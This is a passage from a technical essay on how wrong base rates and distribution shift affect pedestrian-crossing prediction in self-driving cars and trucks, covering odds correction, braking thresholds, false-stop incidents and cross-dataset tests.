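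US traffic signals are timed for pedestrians who walk at 3.5 feet per second. A person walking towards the vehicle's lane at that speed covers 1.4 m in 1.3 seconds, so a car at 25 mph can start braking when they are a stride or two from its path and still stop in time. In 4.1 seconds they cover 4.4 m, more than the width of a typical freeway lane, so the truck has to start braking while they are still that far away. Someone standing on the shoulder, about to start walking, may not have moved by then.

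The prior therefore matters more at high speed. For example, the prior for crossing might be 1% or 10% (all the numbers here are again invented). A person one stride from the lane and walking towards it might give a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which raises the estimate to 91% with the lower prior and 99% with the higher one. The vehicle should brake in both cases. A dim figure on the shoulder 120 m ahead might give a ratio of only 3. The estimates are then 3% and 25%, so a mistake in the prior could easily change what the truck does.

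A mistake is also more likely to be fatal on a freeway. IIHS reports that on average nine out of ten pedestrians hit at 55 mph die. In the crash data from Jackson and colleagues, 56.7% of crashes with people crossing expressways were fatal, compared with 1.1% of crashes involving a turning vehicle. The expressway figure is probably below nine in ten because some drivers had time to brake before impact.

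### What longer-range sensors can and can't fix

Detecting people earlier can make a driving model less reliant on the prior. *Detecting a pedestrian at night*, a short video from Aurora, a US developer of driverless trucks, shows a truck detecting a person on the shoulder from more than 300 m away and moving over a lane. At 65 mph, a truck covers 300 m in about 10 seconds. With the stopping distance above, it would have about 6 seconds to track the person before it had to brake. Changing lanes is also a sensible response to a small risk, because it does little harm if the person stays where they are.

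Aurora's *Detecting a pedestrian running across the highway* shows a harder case, in which somebody at the roadside starts to run into the road as the truck approaches, and the truck slows to let them pass. These impressive examples show what the system can do, but Aurora chose them, so we can't tell from them how often it succeeds. Detecting a person at 300 m is also easier than telling from their posture whether they are about to move.

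Most public driving data would not train a truck to see far enough ahead to stop at highway speed. Ghilotti and colleagues note that the labels in widely used datasets typically reach only 70–100 m. At 65 mph, the truck covers 100 m in 3.4 seconds, less than the 4.1 seconds it needs to stop.

One highway dataset has three-dimensional labels out to 400 m. Among existing detection models trained on it, a camera-only model scored 35.5% on a standard accuracy measure for objects within 50 m, but only 0.3% for those between 150 and 250 m. A model that combined lidar and cameras fell from 32.3% to 22.7% between the same two ranges, and nearly all of that drop occurred by the 50–150 m band. The scores average over cars, signs and other objects, so they don't measure how well the models detect people in particular.

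Of the dataset's 3,828 sequences, 367 (just under 10%) are from night driving. In 2024, 83% of pedestrian deaths on interstates happened in the dark, compared with 55% on local roads. A dataset's share of night driving doesn't have to match the share of deaths that happen at night, but a model trained on this mix would have the least training data from the conditions in which most pedestrian deaths on interstates happen.

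### Truck stops and freight yards

At a truck stop, drivers park in rows and walk to the building for food, showers or paperwork. Many stay overnight and walk back to their trucks in the dark. The route often runs between trailers, with no kerb or crosswalk to separate people from vehicles, and a trailer can hide a person until they step out.

No one seems to have published a count of how often people at truck stops walk into the path of a moving vehicle. National crash statistics don't help much, because NHTSA excludes crashes on private property that the public doesn't regularly use for transport, including some parts of parking lots. Investigations of individual deaths are more useful, though they can't provide a rate.

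Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Run Over by Semi-Trailer at Truck Stop* (2024) describes a 71-year-old driver who had pulled in around noon for a long rest. A trailer crushed him as he walked back to his cab. Another of the department's cases happened on a clear morning in a shipper's wide, open lot. A driver returning to his truck to get its licence plate number walked into the path of a second truck, whose driver was checking his mirrors and lining up with a parking space. The truck hit him with its front corner, then backed up and ran over him again.

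Lighting was a more obvious problem in *Truck Driver Struck by Semi-Tractor When Walking in Parking Lot*, a report from MIFACE, a Michigan programme that investigates deaths at work. The victim wore a reflective vest, but the lot was dark and two of its corner lights were out. A camera-based system would also have trouble detecting a pedestrian there.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 8% of fatal injuries among tractor-trailer and delivery drivers to incidents in which a vehicle hit a person on foot. That figure is several years old and covers roadsides as well as lots. ISHN's *Truckers face hazards off the road as well* reports that the US workplace-safety agency and the trucking industry named parking, backing up, and coupling or uncoupling trailers as the three most common hazards. In all three, a person may have good reason to stand very close to a truck that is about to move.

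The closest substitute for a truck-stop base rate again comes from Indianapolis. Du and colleagues found potential conflicts in 14.5% of pedestrian clips from a mixed category of parking lots, school areas, shopping malls and similar places, compared with 7.9% in urban driving and 6.1% in rural driving. This supports the idea that encounters are riskier in lots than on streets. But the vehicles were cars, and a shopping mall is not much like a truck stop, so I would not use 14.5% as the base rate in a truck's software.

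A truck can hit people with parts that are far from the driver. Based on NHTSA's counts, 16% of pedestrians who died in single-vehicle crashes with large trucks in 2024 were hit by the side or rear of the truck, compared with 2.8% for passenger cars. Those crashes were mostly on public roads. In a truck stop's lot, where trucks turn tightly and reverse, the side and rear probably account for an even larger share of pedestrians hit.

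At these speeds, detecting a person is usually harder than stopping in time. With the same delay and braking as before, a truck at 5 mph stops in about 1.7 m. Ghilotti and colleagues fitted their research truck with three short-range lidars to cover blind spots and objects very close to it. Such sensors could prevent some deaths like the one in the shipper's lot, because software, unlike a driver, doesn't have to choose between watching the mirrors and watching the path ahead. But they can't detect a person behind a parked trailer, so the truck still needs to estimate how likely someone is to step out.

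Aurora's *Prioritizing safety* describes a related test in which a mannequin steps into the road from behind another vehicle or object. In one run the truck changes lanes, and in the other it brakes to a stop because traffic blocks the lane change. In a narrow aisle between parked trucks, a truck can usually only brake.

*MAN TruckScenes* (2024), a public dataset of 747 labelled scenes recorded from trucks, includes logistics terminals as well as the German Autobahn. It could help a model learn what people in a yard look like, but how often people appear in these selected scenes would be a poor guide to how often they appear at a particular truck stop.

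A crossing predictor may also be the wrong tool for a truck stop's parking lot, because the lot has no clear boundary between the road and everywhere else. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries investigators report that in February 2011, a 39-year-old driver was working beside his trailer when another truck swung wide as it pulled out of a parking stall and crushed him against the trailer. To avoid such a collision, a driving system has to predict the area its own cab and trailer will sweep through and check that nobody is in it.

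## Why does a wrong base rate make a prediction unsafe?

If a car's prior for crossing is too low, the car drives on when it should brake, and if the prior is too high, it brakes for people who were not going to cross. A short calculation shows how large these errors can get. It also gives the correction if the two places differ only in how often people cross.

### Correcting the odds

Suppose a crossing predictor gives accurate probabilities in its home city. Under prior shift, people who are about to cross look the same in the new city as in the old one, and so do people who are about to wait. The likelihood ratio for a given sight, *L*, is therefore the same in both places. With *O* for odds, Bayes' rule gives

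$$O_{\text{old}}(C \mid x) = O_{\text{old}}(C) \times L \qquad\qquad O_{\text{new}}(C \mid x) = O_{\text{new}}(C) \times L$$

Dividing the second equation by the first removes *L*:

$$O_{\text{new}}(C \mid x) = O_{\text{old}}(C \mid x) \times \frac{O_{\text{new}}(C)}{O_{\text{old}}(C)}$$

So the operator multiplies the predictor's odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones. This doesn't require knowing the likelihood ratio, which a neural network doesn't report. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves the same rule in terms of probabilities. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, derives a version for any number of outcomes, which would suit a predictor with categories such as "crosses", "waits" and "turns back". This version multiplies each probability by that outcome's new share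 divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The old prior in this formula is the base rate in effect during training, after any class weighting. If the weights make both classes count equally, that prior is 50%, or odds of 1. An operator who instead used 72%, the share of crossers in the core JAAD footage, would make the odds in every corrected estimate too low by a factor of about 2.6.

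### The same cue in two cities

Pelé and colleagues published figures of 2.1% for Nagoya and 41.9% for Strasbourg, which can serve as the two priors. These are shares of crossings, not the probability that a waiting person steps out, so the results below are only illustrations.

Suppose a pedestrian at a red light turns towards the road and leans forward, and that people about to cross do this 10 times as often as people about to wait. In Nagoya, the prior odds of crossing are 0.021/0.979, or 0.0215. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 0.215, which is a probability of 17.7%. In Strasbourg, the prior odds are 0.721, so the new odds are 7.21 and the probability is 87.8%. The table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger cues.

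| Likelihood ratio of the cue | Chance of crossing, prior 2.1% | Chance of crossing, prior 41.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (points to waiting) | 0.2% | 6.7% |
| 1 (no information) | 2.1% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 17.7% | 87.8% |
| 100 | 68.2% | 98.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.5% | 99.9% |

Suppose a car uses the Nagoya prior in Strasbourg and brakes when the chance of crossing reaches 20%. When a person leans forward, it computes a chance of 17.7% and drives on, but the true chance is 88%. The sensors worked and the model weighted the cue correctly, so the error comes from the prior. The correction would have fixed the estimate, because the prior odds in Strasbourg are 33.6 times those in Nagoya. Multiplying the car's odds of 0.215 by 33.6 gives about 7.2, or a chance of 88%.

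A car with the Strasbourg prior has the opposite problem in Nagoya. When a pedestrian leans forward, it computes an 87.8% chance that they will cross and brakes, although 82% of the people who lean forward there will wait. It would also brake for people who show no sign of crossing, because its prior of 41.9% is already above the braking threshold. To drive on, it would need to see a cue almost three times as common among people who wait as among people who cross.

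Both errors can occur in the same model. *HABIT* (Ramesh, Azer and Flohr, 2025) tested driving models in the CARLA simulator, using pedestrians whose movements came from recordings of real people. One model, InterFuser, had no collisions on CARLA's standard test, where pedestrians follow simple scripts, but 5.24 per kilometre on the new test. When every pedestrian crossed from the left, it had 8.35 collisions per kilometre, because it kept predicting that they would walk from right to left. The team attributes this mistake to an imbalance in the training data, which would mean the model had learned a wrong prior about direction. That explanation is plausible, though they didn't test it by retraining the model on balanced data.

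When every pedestrian stood idle instead, 64% of InterFuser's braking events were false alarms. In one case the car stayed stopped for 12 seconds in front of an idle pedestrian. The figure was 33% on the mixed test, but comparing the two needs care because each is the share of braking events in which nobody crossed. That share rises when fewer people cross, even if the model reacts to each person the same way.

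### Where the braking threshold comes from

A planner should brake when braking has the lower expected cost. Let *p* be the chance that the person crosses. Let $C_{\text{false}}$ be the extra cost of stopping rather than driving on if the person stays put, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the extra cost of driving on rather than stopping if the person crosses. Braking is the better choice when $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} \le p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, which means when *p* is at least

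$$t = \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

Elkan derives this threshold and shows that it can be right to act as if something will happen even when it probably won't. A threshold of 20% means that a miss is four times as bad as a false stop, and a threshold of 1% means 99 times as bad.

Hitting a pedestrian is far more than four times as bad as a false alarm, and may be more than 99 times as bad. But a planner makes a new decision many times a second, so after a miss, the car often just has to brake harder a moment later. A miss becomes more serious as the car nears its last chance to stop. A false alarm matters little if the car only eases off the accelerator, but it matters more if the car makes an emergency stop. A sensible planner would therefore use several thresholds, with a lower one for slowing down than for braking hard.

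Even if a miss is only four times as bad as a false stop, a prior that is too low does much more damage in this example than one that is too high. Suppose a false stop counts as one unit of harm and 1,000 people lean forward in each city. In Strasbourg, 878 of them step out. Driving on for everybody causes 3,512 units of harm and braking for everybody causes 122, so a car that drives on because it uses the Nagoya prior causes 3,390 more units than if it had braked. In Nagoya, 177 step out. Driving on causes 708 units and braking causes 823, so a car that brakes because it uses the Strasbourg prior causes 115 more units than if it had driven on.

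With a 1% threshold, the car brakes for the leaning person in both cities with either prior, because the estimates of 17.7% and 87.8% are both far above 1%. This caution protects against a wrong prior unless the prior is below about 0.1%, which with this cue would give an estimate under the threshold. A prior suited to people standing on a freeway shoulder could be that low.

A more cautious car makes more false stops. In Nagoya, even a person who gives no sign of crossing has a 2.1% chance of doing so. A car that brakes whenever the chance is above 1% would stop for 1,000 such people to catch the 21 who cross, and it would hardly get past a busy corner on a green light. An operator that doesn't know the local rate can use the min-max criterion described by Saerens and colleagues, which assumes the least favourable prior. This limits the worst case but reduces performance wherever the real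 rate is more favourable.

Other designers accept more missed collisions. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a backup emergency brake that acts when the main driving system has not dealt with a sudden intrusion. In simulated crossings, the backup braked in only 1.12% of the trials where no collision was coming, but it missed 24.2% of the collisions it could have avoided. This may be acceptable for a backup, since the main system should already have reacted to anyone who had been visible for a while.

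The usefulness of such a brake also depends on the base rate. The simulation had about one avoidable collision for every two harmless encounters, and the brake made 33 correct stops for each false one. On a road where one encounter in 10,000 was heading for a collision, the same error rates would produce almost 150 false stops for each correct one.

### What false stops do

Needless braking can injure people. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) closes an investigation of the robotaxi company Zoox and concludes that hard braking by its cars contributed to four collisions. Three of the collisions caused injuries, and all four involved a vulnerable road user, meaning someone outside a car, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

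One of the crashes happened in Las Vegas in April 2024. According to Zoox, its test vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist accelerating to overtake hit it from behind. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the fault could occur when the light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. Zoox argued that the situation was too rare and its results too mild for the risk to count as a defect, but it recalled the software anyway.

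People inside the car can get hurt too. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that a contractor employing test drivers for Waymo recorded 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. After one unexplained braking event, a driver in Phoenix was unable to work for more than 150 days.

Most false stops end without a crash, though. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes a four-year investigation into whether 695,000 Teslas were prone to slowing for no visible reason. Reports covered about 25,900 cars, and the agency identified no collisions. Typically the car lost 10–20 mph over one to three seconds and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking, which nobody can do in a driverless car. In a similar investigation of Hondas, 3 of 475 reports of false emergency braking described a crash, according to TFLcar's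 *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem*. Neither set of reports is a random sample of false stops, but both suggest that $C_{\text{false}}$ is usually small and occasionally large. It is probably largest for a hard stop with a motorcycle close behind.

These cases are evidence of the harm a car with too high a prior would cause to the people around it, but none of them shows that a wrong prior caused the braking.

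Predicting that somebody will enter the road can also be unsafe. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a robotaxi travelling at over 40 mph as another car crept out of a driveway. The software made what the company calls an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would pull into the lane, planned a path around that movement, and could not respond in time when the car stopped. The vehicles collided, but nobody was injured. A planner that steers behind a pedestrian it expects to keep walking could make the same mistake.

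### More encounters, more collisions

A model with a perfectly correct prior can still become more dangerous in a new place, because the car may meet more people there. A simple identity separates the two effects:

$$\frac{\text{collisions}}{\text{mile}} = \frac{\text{encounters}}{\text{mile}} \times P(\text{crosses into the path}) \times P(\text{car fails to respond})$$

The collision rate per mile is the product of three terms. These are the number of pedestrians the car encounters per mile (exposure), the share of them who cross into its path (a base rate), and the share of those crossings to which the driving system fails to respond. In a hypothetical suburb, the car encounters one pedestrian every 10 miles, 1% of them cross into its path, and the car fails to respond to one in 100,000 of those crossings. That gives one collision per 100 million miles. Downtown, the car encounters 10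 pedestrians a mile, and 5% cross into its path. With 100 times the encounters, 5 times the chance of crossing and the same failure rate, it has 500 times as many collisions per mile, or one every 200,000 miles. To match its suburban collision rate downtown, it would have to fail only once in 50 million crossings.

A wrong prior affects the last term. If the car also kept the suburb's 1% prior downtown, it would react too late to some people, and the failure rate would rise on top of the factor of 500. Lower speeds might reduce it. The terms aren't independent in practice, which is a good reason to measure each of them.

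The middle term also has to describe crossing into the car's path, not just breaking a rule. Pelé and colleagues cite an Australian estimate that crossing on red carries eight times the collision risk of crossing on green. If that estimate held in both cities they studied, the average crossing in Strasbourg would be 3.4 times as risky as the average crossing in Nagoya, although the share of people crossing on red is 20 times as high.

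The same company can have different crash rates in different cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 254 crashes of Waymo vehicles in San Francisco and 134 in Phoenix from June 2025 to April 2026. It estimates that the vehicles drove 36.4 million miles in San Francisco and 46.6 million in Phoenix, which gives rates of 7.0 and 2.9 crashes per million miles. The counts include every kind of crash, whoever caused it, so we can learn little from them about pedestrians in particular. We also can't tell from them whether the cars drove worse in San Francisco or just had more opportunities to crash.

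*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that comparing crashes per mile is better than comparing raw counts, but that the comparison still depends on geography, road type and operational design domain (ODD). Miles are a poor measure of exposure to pedestrians, because a car may encounter none in one mile and 30 in the next.

### How a good accuracy score hides both effects

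Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. If 2.1% of pedestrians cross, a model that predicts "waits" for every pedestrian is 97.9% accurate but never brakes for anyone.

Less extreme errors in the base rate are also hard to see in average accuracy. Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data in which the two classes were equally common, then tested it on data where one class made up only 10%. It was right 90.1% of the time, and 94.0% after they corrected its outputs with the true class shares. Correcting a large error in the base rate raised accuracy by only about four percentage points, but it reduced the number of mistakes by about 40%.

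Pooling places makes this worse. Suppose a test set has 9,800 encounters from the old city, where the model is 98% accurate, and 200 from the new one, where it is 60% accurate. The overall score is 97.2%, less than one percentage point below the old city's score. A change in exposure doesn't affect the score, because accuracy is measured per prediction. In the suburban and downtown example, the car fails on the same fraction of crossings in both places.

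One remedy is to score each kind of encounter separately. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo does this with 35 groups of safety scenarios. A new software release met the company's criteria but scored lower than the previous release in one group of scenarios where pedestrians crossed in front of the car. Engineers examined the individual scenarios and found that the new software braked harder and earlier, while the old software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, so the lower score did not clearly mean worse driving. A single overall score would have given them no reason to look.

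### When the correction fails

The odds correction assumes that the likelihood ratio stays the same. Under conditional shift the ratio changes, and the corrected estimate can be badly wrong. If people in the new city lean forward mainly to look for the bus, the cue might have a likelihood ratio of 1 there instead of 10. With Strasbourg's prior, the correction would then give 87.8% when the true probability is 41.9%. The correction can also give too low an estimate. In a city where almost nobody leans into the road unless they mean to cross, the ratio might be 100. With Nagoya's prior, the correction would then give 17.7% when the true probability is 68.2%.

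Local customs make such changes likely. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests driving models on regional differences, describes a person waiting at a crossing without signals in several countries. According to the benchmark, drivers in Britain should anticipate the crossing before the person steps out, while drivers in China should yield and anticipate late crossings, with e-bikes adding to the uncertainty. These descriptions aren't measurements, but pedestrians who expect cars to stop for them may well wait differently from those who don't.

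The likelihood ratio can change even when each type of pedestrian behaves as before, because the mix of types can change. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* treats each class as a mixture of hidden subclasses. Suppose that some crossers stride out and others drift out looking at a phone. Striders lean forward first 80% of the time, drifters 10%, and people who wait 8%. If all crossers stride, the likelihood ratio for leaning forward is 80/8, or 10. If half of them drift, it falls to 5.6, and if all of them do, it falls to 1.25. Counting how many people cross in the new city would not reveal this change.

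Base rates often change by different amounts in different contexts, and this part of the problem is easier to fix. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) uses a separate shift for each value of a context variable and assumes that the distribution of the other cues, given the behaviour and the context, stays the same. For a car, the context might be the signal state and the length of the walk phase, and each combination would get its own odds ratio.

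When the frequencies and the cues both change, the model needs to be corrected for both. In image-recognition tests, *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) found that aligning only the appearance of each class worked less well than also adjusting the class frequencies, particularly when those frequencies had changed a lot.

The formula fails for behaviour that never appeared in training, because it divides by the old prior odds, which are then zero. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) makes an explicit assumption to keep the ratio of new to old priors finite. The practical problem is worse than the mathematical one, because a model trained without examples of people climbing over a median barrier has had no chance to learn what that looks like, so it lacks the likelihood ratio as well as the prior.

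A prior of exactly zero also prevents sensor evidence from raising the estimate, because zero multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio is still zero. A hand-written rule can create a zero prior, for instance by leaving pedestrians out of the list of things that can appear in a freeway lane. Very small priors are nearly as bad. If the prior is one in a million, a cue has to be about 10,000 times as common among crossers as among non-crossers to bring the estimate up to 1%. A car can hardly collect that much evidence before it has to brake.

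The correction also assumes that the original probabilities were accurate, so any error in them carries over into the corrected ones. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) note in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that this assumption isn't true of modern neural networks, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that such models are often overconfident. If a model trained in Nagoya gives the leaning pedestrian 5% instead of the correct 17.7%, multiplying its odds by 33.6 gives 64% instead of 87.8%.

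### Do rich cues make the prior unnecessary?

A good enough model doesn't need a prior when a person's current behavior provides overwhelming evidence, as in the last row of the earlier table.

A wrong base rate can still change the decision when the evidence is weaker. With a 20% threshold, the two priors lead to different decisions for any likelihood ratio between about 0.35 and 11.7. With a 1% threshold, the range is about 0.014 to 0.47. Changing the threshold moves this range, but its upper end is always 33.6 times its lower end, because that is the ratio of the prior odds. Better sensors and models help by producing evidence outside this range for more people before the car has to commit. But a person who hasn't yet decided to cross may give no cue that any model could detect.

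Even the best possible model needs correcting when the base rate changes. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) works through a case in which two classes start out equally common and then one rises to 80% of the population. The optimal predictor for the first population, though perfectly calibrated there, gives the wrong probabilities for the second. Where it assigns the now more common class a probability of 50%, the correct figure is 80%.

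A stronger version of the objection is that the cues can include features of the place. A model that takes in the width of the road, the signal and the waiting crowd can learn different crossing rates for different streets. If those inputs captured everything that makes the rates differ, moving to a new place would be a covariate shift and the odds would need no correction. *Shift Happens* cautions that a suboptimal model can still perform worse under covariate shift, since it may have learned little about the kinds of street common in the new place.

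The car also can't detect some causes of the differences, such as the length of the walk phase, which differed greatly between the two H Street blocks in Washington. A single camera image of the light doesn't show how long the phase will last. An operator could supply the timing as an input, but that would help only if the training data included enough signals with short walk phases for the model to learn what people do at them.

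## How do trained models perform in cities and countries they have not seen?

Driving models usually do worse in places they have not seen, and some do much worse. It is harder to tell how much of the loss comes from unfamiliar base rates, because the streets, the traffic and often the cameras change too. The ideal evidence would be a zero-shot test, meaning one in a place where the model has no training data, in which only pedestrian behavior differed. Nobody seems to have published one, so the evidence has to come from tests in which several things change at once.

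### Crossing predictors on unfamiliar footage

Researchers normally train and test a crossing predictor on different clips from the same dataset. Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, instead trained eleven models on one dataset and tested them on another. They used PIE, which comes from Toronto, and JAAD, which comes from North America and Europe. They treated JAAD's core set and its full set, with the added bystanders, as separate datasets. By their count, the share of pedestrians who cross differs by a factor of three:

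| Dataset | Pedestrians | Number who cross | Share who cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD, core set | 648 | 402 | 62% |
| PIE | 1,842 | 512 | 28% |
| JAAD, full set | 2,580 | 490 | 19% |

The counts in *ACIT* give a base rate of 72% for the core set rather than 62%, so reported base rates can differ even for the same public dataset.

All eleven models did worse when they were trained on PIE and tested on JAAD, or the reverse. Some did worse than guessing at random in proportion to the class frequencies, which for PIE would mean guessing "crosses" for 28% of the people.

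The two JAAD sets share the same videos, so moving between them changes much less. Models trained on the full set did well on the core set, although the share of crossers there is three times as high. Models trained on the core set did badly on the full set. The most likely explanation is that the core set has few examples of people just walking along a pavement, so a model trained on it hasn't learned what they look like. Moving from the full set to the core set was also easy because the full set includes the core set.

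Base rates can't be the only cause of the losses, because the team weighted the two classes equally in training, which gave every model an effective prior of about 50%. That prior is wrong for all three datasets, and most wrong for full JAAD, but it doesn't explain why a model did better on the dataset it was trained on than on the others. The footage also differed in how large pedestrians appeared, where they stood, how well lit they were and how often something hid them. The datasets also had different rules for choosing whom to label, with PIE covering everyone close enough to the road and JAAD concentrating on people who mean to cross.

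Two scores are common in these tests, AUC and F1, and only F1 depends on the base rate. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen crosser a higher score than a randomly chosen non-crosser, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted crossers who do cross) with recall (the share of actual crossers whom the model identifies). Suppose a model identifies 80% of crossers and wrongly flags 10% of non-crossers. Its F1 is 0.86 if 62% of people cross, but 0.72 if 19% do. Its AUC is the same in both cases because it is equally good at telling the two groups apart. A change in the base rate alone can therefore lower F1, but a clear fall in AUC means that something else has changed.

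Gesnouin's team also averaged the outputs of three copies of each model, one trained on each dataset. For I3D, a network for recognising actions in video, the AUC on PIE was 0.72 for the copy trained on PIE and 0.64 for the average. The copies must have learned different things about what a crossing pedestrian looks like, because if they had differed only in their priors, they would have ranked pedestrians in the same order and averaging would have left the AUC unchanged.

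### What calibration error measures

A planner that compares a probability with a braking threshold needs more than a good ranking. It needs calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Gesnouin and colleagues measured this with expected calibration error. They sorted predictions into bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were right:

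$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin *m*, *n* is the total number of predictions, acc is the share of a bin's predictions that were right, and conf is their average confidence. If a model is 80% confident in its predictions for a group of pedestrians and 60% of those predictions are right, the gap for that bin is 0.20. The expected calibration error averages these gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin.

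Models with nearly the same ranking ability can differ a lot in calibration. Two of the eleven models were PCPA, the predictor that Kotseruba and colleagues introduced with their benchmark, and ResNet, a general image-recognition network that used only a single frame. With three copies of each averaged, PCPA and ResNet had AUCs of 0.64 and 0.63 on full JAAD, and F1 scores of 0.38 and 0.37. PCPA's expected calibration error was 0.12, three times ResNet's 0.04, but ResNet had the larger maximum error in a single bin, 0.44 against 0.28. Which model is safer would depend on whether ResNet's worst bin lies near the braking threshold.

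Good calibration where a model was trained is weak evidence of good calibration elsewhere. Temperature scaling, a common fix that adjusts a model's confidence using held-out data, gave I3D the lowest average calibration error of six methods (0.042) when training and test footage came from the same dataset. With three copies of the model averaged, it ranked second to last, with an error of 0.085. The second test was still not zero-shot, because one copy had always trained on footage from the test dataset.

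Expected calibration error can also miss a wrong prior. The formula uses the model's confidence in whichever outcome it considers more likely, so a 20% chance of crossing counts as 80% confidence in waiting. Suppose a model is deployed in a city where people cross less often than where it was trained, and makes 100 predictions there with 80% confidence. It predicts that 40 people will cross, and 24 do. It predicts that 60 will wait, and 55 do. It is right 79 times out of 100, so the calibration error is only 0.01. But 60% of the first group crossed rather than the predicted 80%, and 8% of the second group crossed rather than the predicted 20%. The model overestimated crossing in both groups, as a model with too high a prior would, and the two errors almost cancel out. An operator can detect a wrong prior by binning predictions by the probability of crossing instead.

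### Newer tests of crossing predictors

More recent models still lose accuracy when one set of weights has to work on several datasets. In *TrajFusionNet+*, Landry and Akhloufi (2026) trained six models on PIE and full JAAD together, then tested them on each dataset separately. This should be easier than a move to a new city, because the models had already trained on footage from both datasets. Still, their own model's F1 on PIE was 0.77, compared with 0.87 when it trained on PIE alone.

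Much of that loss came from removing the car's speed from the inputs, which the team did because JAAD doesn't record speed as a number. Removing it from the model trained on PIE alone lowered F1 from 0.87 to 0.81, more than half of the apparent loss. On full JAAD, F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.65, and removing speed accounted for only 0.02 of that drop.

One older model failed completely. It correctly classified 83% of pedestrians when trained and tested on full JAAD, but only 20% after joint training, with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.20. It labelled almost everyone as a crosser, so its accuracy matched the share of people who crossed, and a car using it would brake for almost everyone. Its AUC was 0.50, so its scores contained no information about who would cross. Correcting the odds for a prior that was too high could stop the constant braking but could not make the model useful.

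Two other predictors show a milder version of the problem. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) reports that they caught 73% and 83% of crossers on full JAAD, but only 27% and 42% of the people they flagged actually crossed. The first predictor therefore raised nearly three false alarms for each correct one. The paper links this to training on balanced data, which would make the models' prior for crossing too high. That is plausible, but weak cues can produce the same numbers.

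A model can score lower in a new country even when it is trained on local footage. Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD*, filmed more than 5,000 pedestrians in a dense South Asian city, often on roads without signals or crosswalks. The crossing-prediction model PCPA had an AUC of 0.71 on this dataset, compared with 0.86 on PIE. Because 70% of the new footage is used for training, the lower score means that crossing is harder to predict in this footage. It doesn't show how a model trained on PIE's Toronto footage would perform there.

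The footage contains a good example of conditional shift. Pedestrians there often start to cross, pause and change direction as they negotiate with traffic. In one clip, a person started to cross but gave up, and the car drove on. In a comparable clip from PIE, the person finished crossing, because drivers in Toronto usually yield. If a model had learned from PIE that people who step into the road will cross, it would be wrong about the person who gave up, even with the correct local base rate.

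### One virtual street, two countries

Virtual reality can remove many of the differences between datasets. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo, who wore headsets and walked across the same simulated two-lane road. Cars drove at 30 km/h, 2.5 to 8.5 seconds apart. Each person did 60 trials, 15 of them with a zebra crossing nearby and 30 with virtual pedestrians who crossed alongside.

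Where there was no zebra crossing, participants waited a median of 12.7 seconds in Tokyo and 9.5 in Saarbrücken. When the virtual pedestrians crossed in a risky 4-second gap, the median gap that German participants accepted fell from 6.5 to 5.5 seconds, while the Japanese median stayed at 6.5.

The team trained models on one country's data and tested them on the other's. They used a small neural network for the first three tasks in the table and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, for the last. Path error is the average distance between the predicted and actual path.

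| Prediction | Test country | Trained in the same country | Trained in the other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted gap, average error | Japan | 1.044 s | 1.054 s |
| Accepted gap, average error | Germany | 1.075 s | 1.086 s |
| Use of the zebra crossing, accuracy | Japan | 94.3% | 90.9% |
| Use of the zebra crossing, accuracy | Germany | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| Path, predicted before the person enters the road | Japan | 0.67 m | 0.95 m |
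| Path, predicted before the person enters the road | Germany | 0.69 m | 0.71 m |
| Path, predicted as the person enters the road | Japan | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
| Path, predicted as the person enters the road | Germany | 0.41 m | 0.44 m |

Gap prediction transferred between the two countries almost without loss. The network relied most on the same three inputs in both: how long the person had waited, how many gaps they had let pass and the largest gap they had missed. People in both countries accepted smaller gaps after letting several pass, so a model could learn that pattern in either place.

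This result is less reassuring than it looks because the median accepted gap was 6.5 seconds in both countries. A model that predicted about the same gap for everybody would also have transferred well, and the network was only partly better than such a model. The middle half of its predictions for Germany spanned 1.5 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for the real gaps.

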